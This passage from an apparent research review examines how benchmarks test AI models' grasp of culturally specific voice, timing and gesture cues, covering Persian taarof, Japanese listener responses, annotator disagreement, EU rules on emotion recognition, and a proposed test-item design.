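Both scores for metre are close to chance. Always choosing the most common metre would have scored 12%, slightly more than the model scored with text. With 347 poems, the 19.6% for audio is too high to be luck, but the correct answers were concentrated in a few metres. The other seven models all scored between 10% and 13% with audio. The result for style means even less, because always choosing the most common style would also have scored 64%.

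The task is possible in writing despite the missing vowels. Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues point out that native readers fill them in from their knowledge of words and grammar. The low text score therefore also reflects gaps in the model's knowledge of Persian.

The task closest to taarof is telling formal speech from informal, because Persian speakers change their wording depending on their relationship with the listener. Models did better with text than with audio here too, which suggests that formality can largely be identified from wording. The audio score may also be too high, because all the formal recordings came from one collection and all the informal ones from another, so a model could have told them apart by sound quality.

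Emotion recognition depends more directly on the voice. Qwen3-Omni did best, with an F1 score of 56 across six emotions, compared with a chance level of 18. None of the 16 tasks has human scores, and none is about taarof. The cultural questions are about poetry and traditional music.

### Do vocal cues transfer between languages?

The shortage of Persian recordings would matter less if models could learn vocal cues in English and apply them to other languages. Two studies from 2026 suggest that whether they can depends on the cue.

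In *Do Speech Emphasis Models Generalize across Languages and Emotions?*, Wei, Aneja and colleagues (2026) studied how well models detect emphasis, which can change the meaning of a sentence. In "You can't sit here", stressing "here" rules out the place, while stressing "sit" rules out the action. They collected 10,000 recordings by voice actors in seven languages and had ten native speakers mark the emphasized words in each. Two types of detector trained on one Romance language, such as Spanish, did nearly as well on a second Romance language as detectors trained on the second language itself. Performance dropped sharply when detectors were transferred between European languages and Mandarin, but training on all seven languages together reduced the drop.

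The likely reason is that Mandarin uses pitch to tell words apart, so a rise in pitch that signals emphasis in Spanish may just be part of a word in Mandarin. The Mandarin listeners also agreed less with each other about which words were emphasized, which would lower any detector's score.

Buitrago, Pareras and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Lingual Transfer in Paralinguistic Speech Tasks*, compared 44 languages on two other tasks. They measured how much a model improved in one language when they added training data from another, and divided this by the improvement from the same amount of data in the first language:

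transfer = gain from the other language ÷ gain from the same language

A value of 1 means the other language helped just as much, and a negative value means it did harm. For identifying a speaker as male or female, nearly all values were close to 1, and 99.97% were positive. For checking whether two recordings came from the same person, only 8.9% were positive. For example, Russian and Belarusian helped each other, but adding Portuguese data made the model worse in German. Buitrago and colleagues suspect that their model's design may have contributed to these losses.

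Neither study tests tones that express respect or reluctance. A speaker's sex is one of the cues most likely to transfer because it affects the voice in similar ways everywhere. Cues to politeness probably transfer only partly, since English speakers who knew no Korean could hear some of the politeness in Korean sentences. Even a detector that transferred perfectly would identify only a soft or slow voice, not what it means in a particular community.

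### Silence, overlap and listener responses in people

Stivers and colleagues (2009) compared the timing of turns in conversation across ten languages. *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) cites their study for the finding that the most common gap between speakers is about 200 milliseconds across languages. That is too short to wait for silence and then plan a reply, so listeners have to predict when the speaker will finish. The paper also cites the study as evidence that timing norms vary between populations. Both findings can be true, because groups can share the same most common gap and still differ in their average gap or in how they interpret a long one.

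People also speak while someone else is talking, often to show that they are listening. English speakers say "mm-hm" or "right". Japanese speakers say short responses called *aizuchi*, such as *un* and *hai*. *Hai* can mean "yes", but as aizuchi it often means only "I'm following".

In *DuplexChat*, Nakata, Saito and Saruwatari (2026) measured such patterns in podcasts. They collected 282,634 hours of English and 132,723 hours of Japanese two-person conversation, then analysed about 700 English and 900 Japanese samples.

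| | Japanese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of speaker per minute | 10.5 | 6.2 |
| Average length of a turn | 4.0 seconds | 7.9 seconds |
| Listener responses per minute | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| Time when both people speak | 21% | 10% |
| Changes of speaker that overlap | 50% | 48% |

The Japanese listeners responded about once every 11 seconds, and the English-speaking listeners about once every 19 seconds. Japanese speakers were hardly more likely than English speakers to start a turn before the other person had finished (last row). The extra overlap probably comes from more frequent listener responses and more changes of speaker.

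Software did all the counting, and the podcasts in the two languages may differ in style. The original recordings also had both voices on one track, so another program had to separate them. It separated the Japanese voices less cleanly, and any trace of one voice left on the other's track could count as overlap. But *Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System* (Ohashi, Iizuka and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference in conversations recorded with a separate track for each speaker. People talked at the same time for 8.1 seconds per minute in Japanese, compared with 3.3 seconds in an earlier set of English conversations.

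Models can learn some of the overlapping speech found in Japanese conversation. Ohashi and colleagues trained Moshi, an English voice model, on Japanese conversations. The two voices in its generated dialogues overlapped for 5.0 seconds per minute, compared with 1.2 seconds for the original English model. Each model produced less overlap than people speaking its language, and the measurements don't show whether the overlaps came at suitable moments.

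### How a fixed rule can penalize normal conversation

Tests of full-duplex voice models, which can listen and speak at the same time, usually apply fixed time limits. A typical rule requires the model to reply within a set time after the user finishes and to stay silent while the user pauses.

Suppose a test allows one second for a reply. In a community where people answer elders after about a fifth of a second, a model that did the same would pass. In another, people might wait a second and a half to show that they are considering the question, and a model that learned to do this would fail nearly every time. A model that replied sooner would score better there, even though it would seem rude to its users. The test would also penalize a model for leaving the silences that some of CCBENCH's simulated Māori users wanted.

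The length of a sound can cause the same problem. *M3-DuplexBench* (Fukuda, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested full-duplex models in English and Japanese with the same cut-offs for both languages. Speech lasting up to 0.8 seconds counts as a listener response, and the model should keep talking through it. Longer speech counts as a turn. A turn that overlaps with the other speaker by more than 0.4 seconds counts as an interruption, and the model should stop quickly.

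Their counts for natural conversation suggest that the rule may not suit Japanese. Their natural recordings had about 218 listener responses an hour in Japanese and 103 in English, much as other studies would predict. But they also had about 322 interruptions an hour in Japanese and 110 in English. Japanese speakers may really have interrupted each other three times as often, or the recordings may have captured different kinds of conversation. Some of the "interruptions" may also have been longer aizuchi, such as *aa, sō nan desu ka* ("oh, is that so?"), which can easily last a second. A model that kept talking after such a response would lose marks, even though the listener wanted it to continue.

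The benchmark handles replies better because it also compares the model's timing with a person's at the same point in the conversation, which allows for a slow answer where the person also answered slowly.

The two Japanese models had trouble telling the end of a turn from a pause. LLM-jp-Moshi started speaking after 84.0% of finished turns, but also during 69.1% of pauses. J-Moshi, the model that Ohashi and colleagues built, started speaking after 31.5% of finished turns and during 22.8% of pauses. For Moshi-RL, an English model, the figures were 95.8% and 25.5%. The English and Japanese models had different training, so these scores cannot show that Japanese timing is harder to learn. Fukuda and colleagues also tested how models react to listener responses, but not whether the models give any, so an assistant could score well without saying *un* while a Japanese user talks.

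### Timing that depends on what the speaker wants

Shamsaie and Modarressi argue that the right timing for a response depends on what the speaker wants, so neither silence nor overlap is a failure in itself. A person who asks a rhetorical question may not want an answer, and someone telling a story may welcome an "mm-hm" mid-sentence. Their benchmark, TACT, published in September 2026, has 9,728 moments from conversations. At least three people labelled each moment with what the speaker wanted, such as an immediate answer, time for thought, or the chance to continue.

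For each of these purposes, the researchers worked out when people tend to respond. After a question that calls for an immediate answer, people nearly always reply, usually within half a second. After a thoughtful question, the typical delay is 1.9 seconds. When a speaker has paused but wants to continue, saying nothing is acceptable about 90% of the time. Invited listener responses usually begin before the speaker has finished.

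The score for timing compares the model with this human pattern at every moment:

penalty = ∫ *w*(*t*) (*P*(*t*) − *S*(*t*))² d*t*

*P*(*t*) is the share of people who would have started speaking by time *t*. *S*(*t*) is 0 until the model starts speaking and 1 afterwards, and *w*(*t*) gives more weight to the moments that matter most for the speaker's purpose. If the model is already talking when only 10% of people would have started, that moment adds (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 before weighting. If 80% would have started, it adds 0.04. A slightly early reply therefore adds little to the total, whereas a fixed time limit might treat it as a complete failure.

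The full score also covers the length of a response and disruptive overlap. The best of the 11 systems, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, scored 0.47 out of 1, compared with 0.86 for people and 0.18 for a system that never spoke. Moshi replied so fast that it ranked second under a fixed time limit, but it ranked tenth on TACT. It responded within a second to at least 95% of rhetorical questions, thoughtful questions, and pauses in which the speaker wanted to continue. People replied that fast to only 7% of rhetorical questions and 12% of thoughtful ones.

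The models rarely gave listener responses while the speaker was still talking. When a speaker invited a response, people gave one before the end of the sentence 63% of the time. PersonaPlex did so in 14% of cases, and every other model in fewer than 6%. When the models did respond, they typically spoke for 8.4 seconds, while a person would have spoken for about one second.

TACT's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings, compared with 0.46 for fixed limits. But the human pattern comes entirely from English conversations. Using it unchanged for Japanese could reproduce the problem it was meant to solve, because the standard for a normal listener response would still be an English speaker's. Shamsaie and Modarressi say that others can recalculate the pattern for different languages.

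The models also failed to adapt to individual speakers. Each model received a profile of the speaker's habits, such as how long that person tended to pause. Swapping in the profile of someone with the opposite habits made almost no difference to when the models spoke, whereas people's timing changed considerably with the speaker. Models that hardly respond to a description of one person's pauses are unlikely to adjust to the pausing habits of a whole community.

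One result comes closer to separating culture from language. The best system scored 0.07 lower with speakers of Indian English than with North Americans, while the human scores were about the same for both groups. Both groups spoke English, so the language alone cannot explain the gap. It may come from differences in conversational habits or from the model's difficulty with the accent.

### Cultural questions these tests do not ask

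None of the tests described here measures whether a model can use a driver's tone to judge how likely a Persian offer is to be sincere. PARSA-Bench is in Persian but doesn't include this question. LISTEN varies the voice while keeping the words neutral, as a taarof test would need to, but it is in English and covers emotions rather than sincerity.

The tests also don't show how long a pause before "yes" must be to suggest reluctance to a Japanese or Iranian listener, or whether a model's spoken refusal would sound courteous to either. SpeechParaling-Bench grades polite voices, but only in English and Chinese, and it uses the same criteria for both.

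None of these studies plays the same recording to two communities that share a language and asks each what the speaker meant. This would be the clearest way to separate the effects of culture from those of language. Wei and colleagues already have Portuguese recordings from Portugal and Brazil, and Spanish ones from Spain and Latin America. They asked listeners which words the speaker had emphasized. If listeners on both sides of the Atlantic also rated how polite each recording sounded, any consistent disagreement would be hard to attribute to vocabulary. Researchers could then test whether a model predicts each group's ratings.

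## Who decides what a cue means, and what may be inferred from it?

A model can predict how a community interprets a gesture or tone of voice only if members of that community largely agree. Benchmark builders usually ask a few local people and keep the items on which most give the same answer. This works for the name of a rice cake, but people from the same country often disagree about what a smile or a pause means. Even when they agree on what a gesture means socially, they may not know what the person making it feels, and European law restricts some uses of AI to infer people's emotions.

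### When annotators disagree

In VideoNorms, the benchmark of American and Chinese television clips, three people from the relevant country checked each item that Gemini 2.0 Pro had drafted. All three agreed on 54.0% of the American items but only 14.2% of the Chinese ones. All three differed on 8.2% of the American items and 40.8% of the Chinese ones.

The annotators' edits suggest that these figures have a cause other than greater ambiguity in Chinese norms. Varimalla and colleagues counted how often the annotators changed each part of Gemini's drafts.

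| Part of the draft | Changed in American items | Changed in Chinese items |
|---|---|---|
| The setting and the characters' relationship | 5% | 57% |
| The norm | 17% | 58% |
| Whether the character follows the norm | 14% | 26% |
| Verbal evidence | 23% | 65% |
| Non-verbal evidence | 20% | 54% |

The setting is mostly a matter of fact, such as whether two characters are colleagues or siblings. Chinese viewers can presumably tell which characters in a Chinese sitcom are siblings, so Gemini probably described many of the Chinese clips badly.

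Poor drafts also reduce agreement directly, because annotators who leave a draft alone automatically agree, while those who rewrite it may each choose a different norm. If the annotators edited independently, all three would leave the norm unchanged in about 57% of American items (0.83³) and 7% of Chinese ones (0.42³). The actual rates of full agreement are fairly close to these, so differences in editing could explain most of the gap between the American and Chinese items.

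When annotators agreed on the norm, they were about equally consistent in both countries on whether the character had followed it. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.67 across the four shows from each country. But this comparison omits items on which people disagreed about the norm, and the Chinese half had far more of those.

The annotators may account for some of the difference. There were only three per country, so one person who liked to rephrase things could change the rates considerably. All six were between 25 and 29, had a university degree and grew up speaking one language. A wider sample might well have disagreed more, for example about how a young employee should greet a manager.

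The American agreement rate may also be too high. Annotators saw Gemini's answer before giving their own, which Varimalla and colleagues acknowledge may have influenced them. The 54% therefore partly reflects how readily three people accepted the same suggestion. In a pilot, the researchers had asked people to write the norms from scratch, but this took too long and allowed too many competing answers. Drafts by local writers would help show how much of the gap between the countries came from Gemini.

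Much of this uncertainty is not visible in the final benchmark. When only two of the three annotators agreed, the researchers asked two more people and kept the item if four of the five agreed. At most 71 of the 269 Chinese items can have had full agreement at first, so at least 198 (74%) depended on the extra votes. Nearly all of the 273 American items could have had full agreement from the start.

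High agreement does not prove that annotators know a culture, either, because people can share a misunderstanding. In the human study for TaarofBench, Gohari Sadr and colleagues found an agreement score of 76% among non-Iranians, the same as among heritage speakers, but the non-Iranians gave the expected response much less often in scenes that called for taarof.

### Is a country a culture?

In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 cultural benchmarks, including BLEnD, CulturalBench and NormAd. They object that many benchmark builders treat a country as a single culture and a handful of annotators as its representatives. One benchmark, SeaExam, puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under the same label.

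They also criticize using majority votes as correct answers, because this treats disagreement as noise even though people in any culture argue about its norms. They object that test writers remove context, including tone, history and differences in power.

The review is a position paper, and its benchmark ratings are sometimes inconsistent. For example, AlKhamissi and colleagues do not mark NormAd or CulturalBench as treating countries as cultures, although both sort their questions by country. This inconsistency makes the ratings a poor basis for ranking benchmarks, but it does not refute the review's general criticism.

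Varimalla and colleagues accept much of it. They write that a lack of data forced them to treat the United States and China as uniform, and call their benchmark "a practical starting point". They also warn against using it to infer an individual's traits from national averages, a mistake known as the ecological fallacy.

There is a reasonable case for starting with countries, because researchers can recruit people by country fairly easily, and people who live in the same country often share schools, laws and television. AlKhamissi and colleagues would also keep nationality, but as one layer among many, along with local, religious and migrant communities.

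A country label is a better guide to some cues than to others. "Bulgaria" is a useful guide to what a headshake traditionally means. The country is probably a worse guide to how many times a passenger in Iran should insist on paying, since that may vary with age, city and how well the two people know each other.

### Keeping the disagreement

Researchers can keep the full spread of answers instead of only the majority's choice. Suppose that, after watching a clip of the driver, 60% of Iranian viewers say they would keep insisting on paying and 40% say they would accept the free ride. A majority-based answer key would mark acceptance as wrong. A test that kept the spread would reward a model for answering that Iranians are divided, and penalize one that presented either choice as certain.

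AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend recording such disputes and letting communities decide which ones matter. Varimalla and colleagues plan to release all their annotators' answers for research on disagreement, but three annotators are too few to measure how much people disagree. Even with five annotators, if three chose the same answer, the share of the population who would choose it could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

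The numbers also don't explain why people disagree. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, propose finding out through discussion. They borrow the term "thick" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who used the example of a wink. A thin description would be that someone closed one eye, while a thick description would explain whether the person was sharing a secret, flirting, making fun of somebody else's wink or practising.

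Qadri and colleagues worked with 37 people from India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. Participants wrote prompts for an image generator, judged the resulting pictures on their own, and then discussed them in four-hour workshops. They noticed factual mistakes, but they also considered whether:

- something they expected was missing
- the details belonged to another region or community
- the parts of the scene made sense together
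- the picture gave a misleading impression of their culture.

One Pakistani participant objected to a picture of women wearing jewellery at the Press Club, saying that women go there to protest but these looked as if they had come for a picnic. Such a picture could misrepresent how people behave even if every object in it were accurate.

The discussions also exposed differences within countries. Pakistani participants argued about whether pictures of women should show traditional or Western clothes. One described ten days of festivities for the holiday of Nauroz in Skardu, including egg contests, while another had never heard of people celebrating it in Lahore or Karachi. A vote would have recorded their disagreement, but not that they came from places with different customs.

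Participants who felt that a picture was wrong sometimes struggled to explain why and said only that it had "a vibe". A marker could not easily use that description to judge other pictures.

Qadri and colleagues would keep thin tests for checking facts, such as whether a picture shows the right tower. By the same logic, researchers could time a driver's pause themselves and hold a workshop for Iranians to discuss what it meant. Thick evaluation takes far more time, though, and its results may not apply elsewhere. A confident participant might also sway the others, so it helps that everyone first judged the pictures alone. The study covered only generated images, so it is uncertain how well the method would work for voices or movements.

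### Can an AI judge decide?

Researchers often use language models as judges because human judges are slow and expensive. The judge in TaarofBench received the expected response, but judging is harder when the model must infer what people in a particular country would think.

Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026), in *CuBEs*, tested this with 60 people, five with a national or ethnic connection to each of 12 countries. Each person read 31 short scenes and answered "yes", "partially" or "no" to whether an AI had behaved badly, for example by showing political bias or encouraging a delusion, giving 1,860 labels in total. In a Filipino scene, the user suspected *usog*, a folk explanation for illness. The AI named medical causes but helped the user keep a log of events for a doctor. Annotators had to decide whether this help validated the belief.

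The scenes covered 11 general questions, such as whether practical help counts as validation. The most common answer was the same for all 12 countries on only one question. Four AI models then judged the same scenes. Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers chose as their judge, matched the human majority 67.7% of the time. Ayad and colleagues conclude that AI judges tend to give the same typical answer everywhere and adjust too little for local views.

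The finding is plausible, but the experiment probably exaggerates the cultural differences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had adapted the scenes to each country, so people in different countries read different texts. Some may have reacted differently because the details of the scenes differed, rather than because they held different standards.

People connected to the same country also disagreed with each other. Their agreement averaged 0.28 on a scale like Fleiss's kappa, ranging from 0.10 for France to 0.54 for Nigeria. With such small groups, the most common answer could easily depend on who took part. If every country really favoured the same answer and each group had an 80% chance of picking it, all 12 groups would pick it only 7% of the time (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07). An AI judge that answered consistently would seem to miss cultural differences that were partly random.

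The AI judges also agreed with the majority most often in countries where people agreed with each other, so some of their apparent mistakes may be on questions with no clear local answer. All the scenes were in written English, so the study provides no direct evidence of how well AI judges interpret gestures or voices.

It is safer to have people supply the answers and an AI judge compare replies with those answers, as in TaarofBench. Researchers still need to check the judge separately for each language and community. In MMAC-bench, for example, the judges were much less reliable in Tamil than in English, a gap that an overall average could have hidden.

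### What a gesture means and what a person feels

A driver in Iran who puts his hand on his chest can be making a courteous gesture whether he feels generous, bored or annoyed. Iranians can explain or argue about the gesture's social meaning because it depends on a shared convention, but what the driver feels is a fact about him that annotators can't establish by voting.

Because of display rules, people's expressions often differ from their feelings. If someone smiles to hide anger and three annotators label them "amused", the annotators agree about the expression but are wrong about the feeling. Scientists have questioned inferring emotions from faces, so this is a general problem for emotion labels.

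To advise the passenger, a model mainly needs to know what the driver's behaviour conveys and what a polite person would do next. It may also need to judge whether he expects to be paid. It seldom needs to know whether he privately resents the passenger, which is harder to determine and more intrusive to ask about.

### What European law allows

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the ban protects workers and students because employers and schools have power over them. Under European Commission guidelines, the ban also covers hiring and school admissions.

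Lawmakers also doubted the science. The European Commission's *Recital 44* page reproduces their explanation that expressions of emotion "vary considerably across cultures and situations, and even within a single individual". Better cultural training might help with variation across cultures, but would not remove variation across situations or within one person.

The exceptions are narrow. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud, and the medical exception does not cover general monitoring for stress or burnout. Pain and tiredness do not count as emotions, so a system that detects fatigue in professional drivers falls outside the ban.

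A system may also detect an obvious smile, hand movement or raised voice, as long as nobody infers an emotion from them. Suppose a hotel in Paris uses AI to train its receptionists. The system could tell a trainee that he bowed too briefly for a Japanese guest, but not that he felt contempt. "You sounded disrespectful" is harder to classify. The remark could describe how a guest would interpret his voice, but it could also attribute an attitude to him, and the Commission treats attitudes as emotions under the ban.

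The treatment of written text is more controversial. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses biometric data, meaning data from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as their face. Horiuchi (2026) points out in *Governing Mental-State Inference* that the ban itself does not mention biometric data. The Commission nevertheless interprets the ban as limited to such data, and so as excluding written text. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

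On this interpretation, the ban prohibits an employer from using AI to detect anger in employees' voices, but not in their emails. An employer might argue that analysing a transcript of a phone call also falls outside the ban, provided the system uses only the words. Other laws could still apply.

Horiuchi criticizes this kind of distinction between sources of data. If an employer rejects an applicant because software labels them emotionally unstable, the harm is much the same whether the software analysed their writing or signals from their brain. Horiuchi proposes the same basic duties for all such decisions, with extra duties for more intrusive methods.

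There is still good reason to give faces and voices special protection, because people can usually reread an email before sending it but can hardly control their expression and tone throughout a working day. That justifies stricter rules for cameras and microphones, but it doesn't justify leaving text without safeguards. *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (2026), which mainly predicts emotions from text, recommends telling people they are being monitored and having a person review important predictions. Its system can also decline to predict.

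Outside work and education, the Act generally classes emotion recognition as high-risk instead of banning it. An EU law amending the Act, in force since 27 July 2026, has delayed the duties that come with this classification. According to Horiuchi, they will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The unofficial guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the amendment did not roll back any rule already in force. As of December 2026, the ban at work and in education therefore still applies, but the high-risk duties do not yet apply.

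Data protection law can also restrict emotion recognition. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken EU data protection rules by using AI to analyse emotions in the voices of customers and employees, and ordered the bank to stop.

If the taxi ride took place in Paris, a taxi company that monitored its drivers' voices for irritation would probably break the ban. A passenger's assistant that judged whether an offer was sincere is a less clear case, because it would infer an intention. The Act defines emotion recognition to include inferring intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions. The Dutch data protection authority believes the ban covers both.

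### Guessing a user's culture

An assistant that knows many norms still has to decide which ones to apply. It could guess from the user's face, name or accent, but these are poor evidence of how a particular person behaves. In Gohari Sadr and colleagues' study, heritage speakers, who had family ties to Persian, gave the expected response in taarof scenes much less often than native speakers did. An assistant that assumed all heritage speakers followed taarof might treat a sincere "no, thank you" as a polite formality.

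Such guesses may also create legal problems. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025) lists systems that infer sensitive information from biometric data among those the Act prohibits. A system that guessed a user's religion from their face to choose suitable manners could come close to breaking that rule.

The setting is often better evidence than a person's appearance. A taxi ride in Tehran is a good reason to consider taarof, whatever the passenger looks like. The assistant can ask users about their own preferences. An Iranian user might reply, "Explain taarof when I need it, but be direct with me."

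A single setting for each account would be too crude, because people adapt to their surroundings. One of Qadri and colleagues' Indian participants dressed differently in her village and in the city, and a user might want an assistant to be formal with their grandparents and relaxed with their friends. People may also find it hard to state norms that they follow without thinking. And a user's preference covers only that user, so an assistant can't infer from it what the driver means by his offer.

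It is also unclear whether models would follow a stated preference over other signals. When Gohari Sadr and colleagues removed the words "in Iran" from their English scenes, the scores of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3 hardly changed. Translating the scenes into Persian had raised their scores sharply, so these older models evidently reacted much more to the language than to the named country.

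This experiment suggests that a Persian speaker who asked for directness could still get taarof, but it does not settle the question, because a country is not a personal preference. Researchers who test a model with the same questions in different accents could also state a preference in some of the questions and check whether the reply follows the preference or the accent.

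## How could a cultural evaluation include sight and sound?

Researchers can test whether a model understands non-verbal cues by playing it a recording and comparing its answer with what local people say. The US military has funded a large project of this kind, but the public part of the project's evaluation did not require a comparison that would show whether a system had used the cues.

### The US programme on cultural understanding

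DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the Computational Cultural Understanding (CCU) programme to help staff who speak only one language talk with people from other cultures. The programme aimed for rough parity with human interpreters, who explain customs as well as translate, according to *DARPA Computational Cultural Understanding (CCU) Program* (2026) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST evaluated the systems, and its *Past Projects* lists the programme as running from 2022 to 2025.

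*Computational Cultural Understanding Program Evaluation Plan for Eval3* (Tong, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) describes tasks such as finding norms in a conversation, identifying emotions and rating how positive or negative they were from 1 to 1,000. By January 2025, the program's test data covered Mandarin, Spanish, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Turkish, in text, audio and video. The organizers kept some norms secret until after the evaluation, so a system could not do well just by learning a list.

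For the norm task, people checked a sample of the norms each system reported. The main score was precision, the share of those norms that the checkers confirmed. Precision does not fall when a system misses a norm, so a system could score well by reporting only the most obvious cases. The organizers planned to annotate a very small part of the data in full to show how much each system missed.

In 2024, NIST opened a smaller evaluation, OpenCCU, to outside researchers. NIST's *Call to TREC 2024* (2024) announced it as one of 14 tracks at TREC, an annual workshop where teams test their systems on shared data. *Evaluation Plan for Computational Cultural Understanding Program Open Evaluation* (Tong, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) lists about 1,200 Mandarin recordings for development, 1,200 for a pilot and 2,400 for the formal evaluation. All came from internet videos.

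The systems had to find ten kinds of behaviour, including greeting, thanking, apologizing, criticizing and refusing a request. They also had to say whether the speaker had followed or broken the norm. But people mostly thank or refuse with words, so a good transcript would often be enough to find these behaviours. Tone matters more for judging whether a refusal was polite, but the scoring rules only cover whether the system found the refusal.

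Teams could use the picture, the sound or both, and did not have to submit separate results for each, so even a high score would not show that a system had interpreted a non-verbal cue. NIST required participants to write a paper, but its *The Thirty-Third Text REtrieval Conference (TREC 2024) Proceedings* lists none from this track and gives no reason. NIST's web page *Computational Cultural Understanding Open Evaluation (OpenCCU)* (2023), last updated before the evaluation took place, has no scores either.

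CIRANO, an interpreting app that came out of the programme, warns an English speaker about possible offence and suggests other wording. According to Schendel and Kerlin's *An Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Tool for Real-Time Intercultural Competence Instruction*, it detects broken norms and some emotions from word choice, tone and volume. In March 2025, 19 students of Mandarin each used it for about ten minutes to talk in English to a teacher who spoke Mandarin. Some had to decline a Chinese friend's invitation without damaging the friendship.

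About 80% of the students said they had adjusted their approach because of the app's suggestions. Some also changed their tone until the app rated it closer to "neutral". That may not have been an improvement, since a friend whose invitation you decline might prefer to hear some regret. All the students used the full app, so the pilot cannot show whether detecting tone made it more useful than checking the words alone.

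### Choosing what to measure

A test also needs a clear definition of the ability it measures. In *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation*, Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues (2026) object that researchers use terms such as "cultural awareness" and "cultural competence" interchangeably. They propose three levels, which the table illustrates with the taxi ride.

| Level | Question | What a model might do |
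|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Does the model know the custom? | Explain that Iranian drivers often refuse payment out of politeness |
| Sensitivity | How does it present the custom? | Explain this without calling the driver dishonest or implying that all Iranians behave alike |
| Competence | Does it adapt as the conversation goes on? | Stop telling the passenger to insist once the driver clearly means it |

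Nejadgholi and colleagues classify BLEnD and CulturalBench as tests of awareness and SocialCC as a test of competence. They argue that a test of competence needs several turns of conversation. For example, a user could mention a religious rule after the model's first answer, and the test would score whether the model revised its advice.

Nejadgholi and colleagues' levels draw on three theories of how people deal with cultural differences. One of these, cultural intelligence, includes the ability to adapt tone, turn-taking, gesture and pace. The levels cover only what a model does with language, partly to avoid crediting it with human attitudes. That is a good reason to leave out attitudes, but a voice assistant's tone is as observable as its words, so the levels could also cover tone.

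*A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (2026) recommends defining an ability, then choosing indicators of it, then deciding how to measure them. In the taxi example, the ability is recognizing when a courtesy has become a real offer, and the model's advice to the passenger is a suitable indicator.

### Building one test item

The test item should start after the driver first offers a free ride, when his manner could change the answer. Suppose the passenger has already insisted on paying and is holding out the money, and the driver says again, "Be my guest this time." The passenger can either offer the money once more or thank him and accept.

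A Persian-speaking actor then records the sentence twice. In the ritual version, the driver needs the fare and is being polite. In the sincere version, he has enjoyed the conversation and wants to give the ride as a gift. The director should tell the actor these reasons but not which gestures or tone to use, because otherwise the recordings would show only what the director thinks sincerity looks like.

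Several actors should record both versions of the offer, so that a model cannot succeed by learning one person's habits. The camera, lighting, microphone and background noise must be the same in both versions. If all the sincere offers were recorded in a quieter car, for example, a model could tell the versions apart by the noise.

Next, Iranians who have not seen the script judge what the passenger should do. Each person should see only one version, because comparing the two would make a small difference easier to notice. Suppose 20 people judge each recording, and the researchers keep a recording if at least 15 choose the intended answer. If everyone were guessing, a recording would pass about 2% of the time, and both versions would pass about once in 2,300 attempts.

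If researchers record many takes and keep the successful ones, a few of those will have passed by chance, so new judges should check the final choices. Other groups should hear only the sound or see only the picture. Their answers would show whether the difference lies in the driver's voice, in his face and hands, or in the combination.

If the judges disagree, perhaps because Iranians rely much more on the situation than on delivery, the item should not count against a model. The result would still be worth publishing, because it would suggest that written tests of taarof miss less than they seem to.

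The last step is to add a matching scene from another culture. For example, an American has already declined a lift home, and a colleague says, "Really, I can drop you off." An American actor records a version in which the colleague hopes the answer is no and one in which the offer is genuine, and American judges check both. Each set now has four recordings, each with two possible answers. A model that guesses has this chance of getting the whole set right:

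1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16, or 6.25%

A model that always gives the same answer gets no sets right. But the model must receive each recording separately. If it received each culture's two versions together and could use the fact that their answers differ, its chance of guessing a whole set correctly would rise to 1 in 4.

Scoring whole sets is strict. A model that got 80% of individual recordings right would get all four right in only about 41% of sets (0.8⁴), if its mistakes were independent. Researchers should therefore report scores for both individual recordings and whole sets.

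A model could still answer every item in this set correctly with a single rule, such as "hesitation means no", if the rule worked in both countries. Some sets therefore need cues whose meaning differs between countries. For example, a set could contain a nod and a headshake from a traditional Bulgarian and the same two movements from a German, so that no single rule about nodding would give four correct answers.

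### Five ways to present the same item

Like MMAC-bench, the test would present each item in several forms, all with the same description of the setting and the same question about what the passenger should do.

| Condition | What the model also receives |
|---|---|
| Transcript | The driver's words in writing |
| Signal alone | Silent video, plus sound filtered so that the pitch, loudness and pauses remain but nobody can make out the words |
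| Both | The transcript and the full recording |
| Description | The transcript and a note such as "He pauses for two seconds, then speaks quietly while looking at the money" |
| Mismatched signal | The transcript, with the picture from one version and the voice from the other |

The main result is the gain from the signal, calculated separately for each culture:

gain = score with both − score with transcript

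The transcript is the same for the ritual and sincere versions, but the correct answers are opposite. A model that always gives the same answer to the same text will therefore score exactly 50% from the transcript alone. A clearly different score would point to a mistake in the test, such as a file name that reveals the answer. Other tests have no built-in baseline, so researchers must measure one, as Varimalla and colleagues did for VideoNorms.

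Using the transcript as the baseline helps separate the effect of tone from the effect of words. *MINERVA-Cultural* (2026), a test with long videos from different cultures, reports that adding sound to silent video improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance by 4.32% on average and by 8.15% for Taiwan. But the sound included dialogue, so much of the improvement could have come from the words.

The "both" condition includes the transcript because a model given only the recording might fail by mishearing the words. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) compared the same conversations as transcripts and as speech in ten languages, and found that a model's performance with transcripts did not reliably predict its performance with speech.

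The numbers below are invented to show how to interpret the results. They give the percentage of individual recordings that two imaginary models judge correctly.

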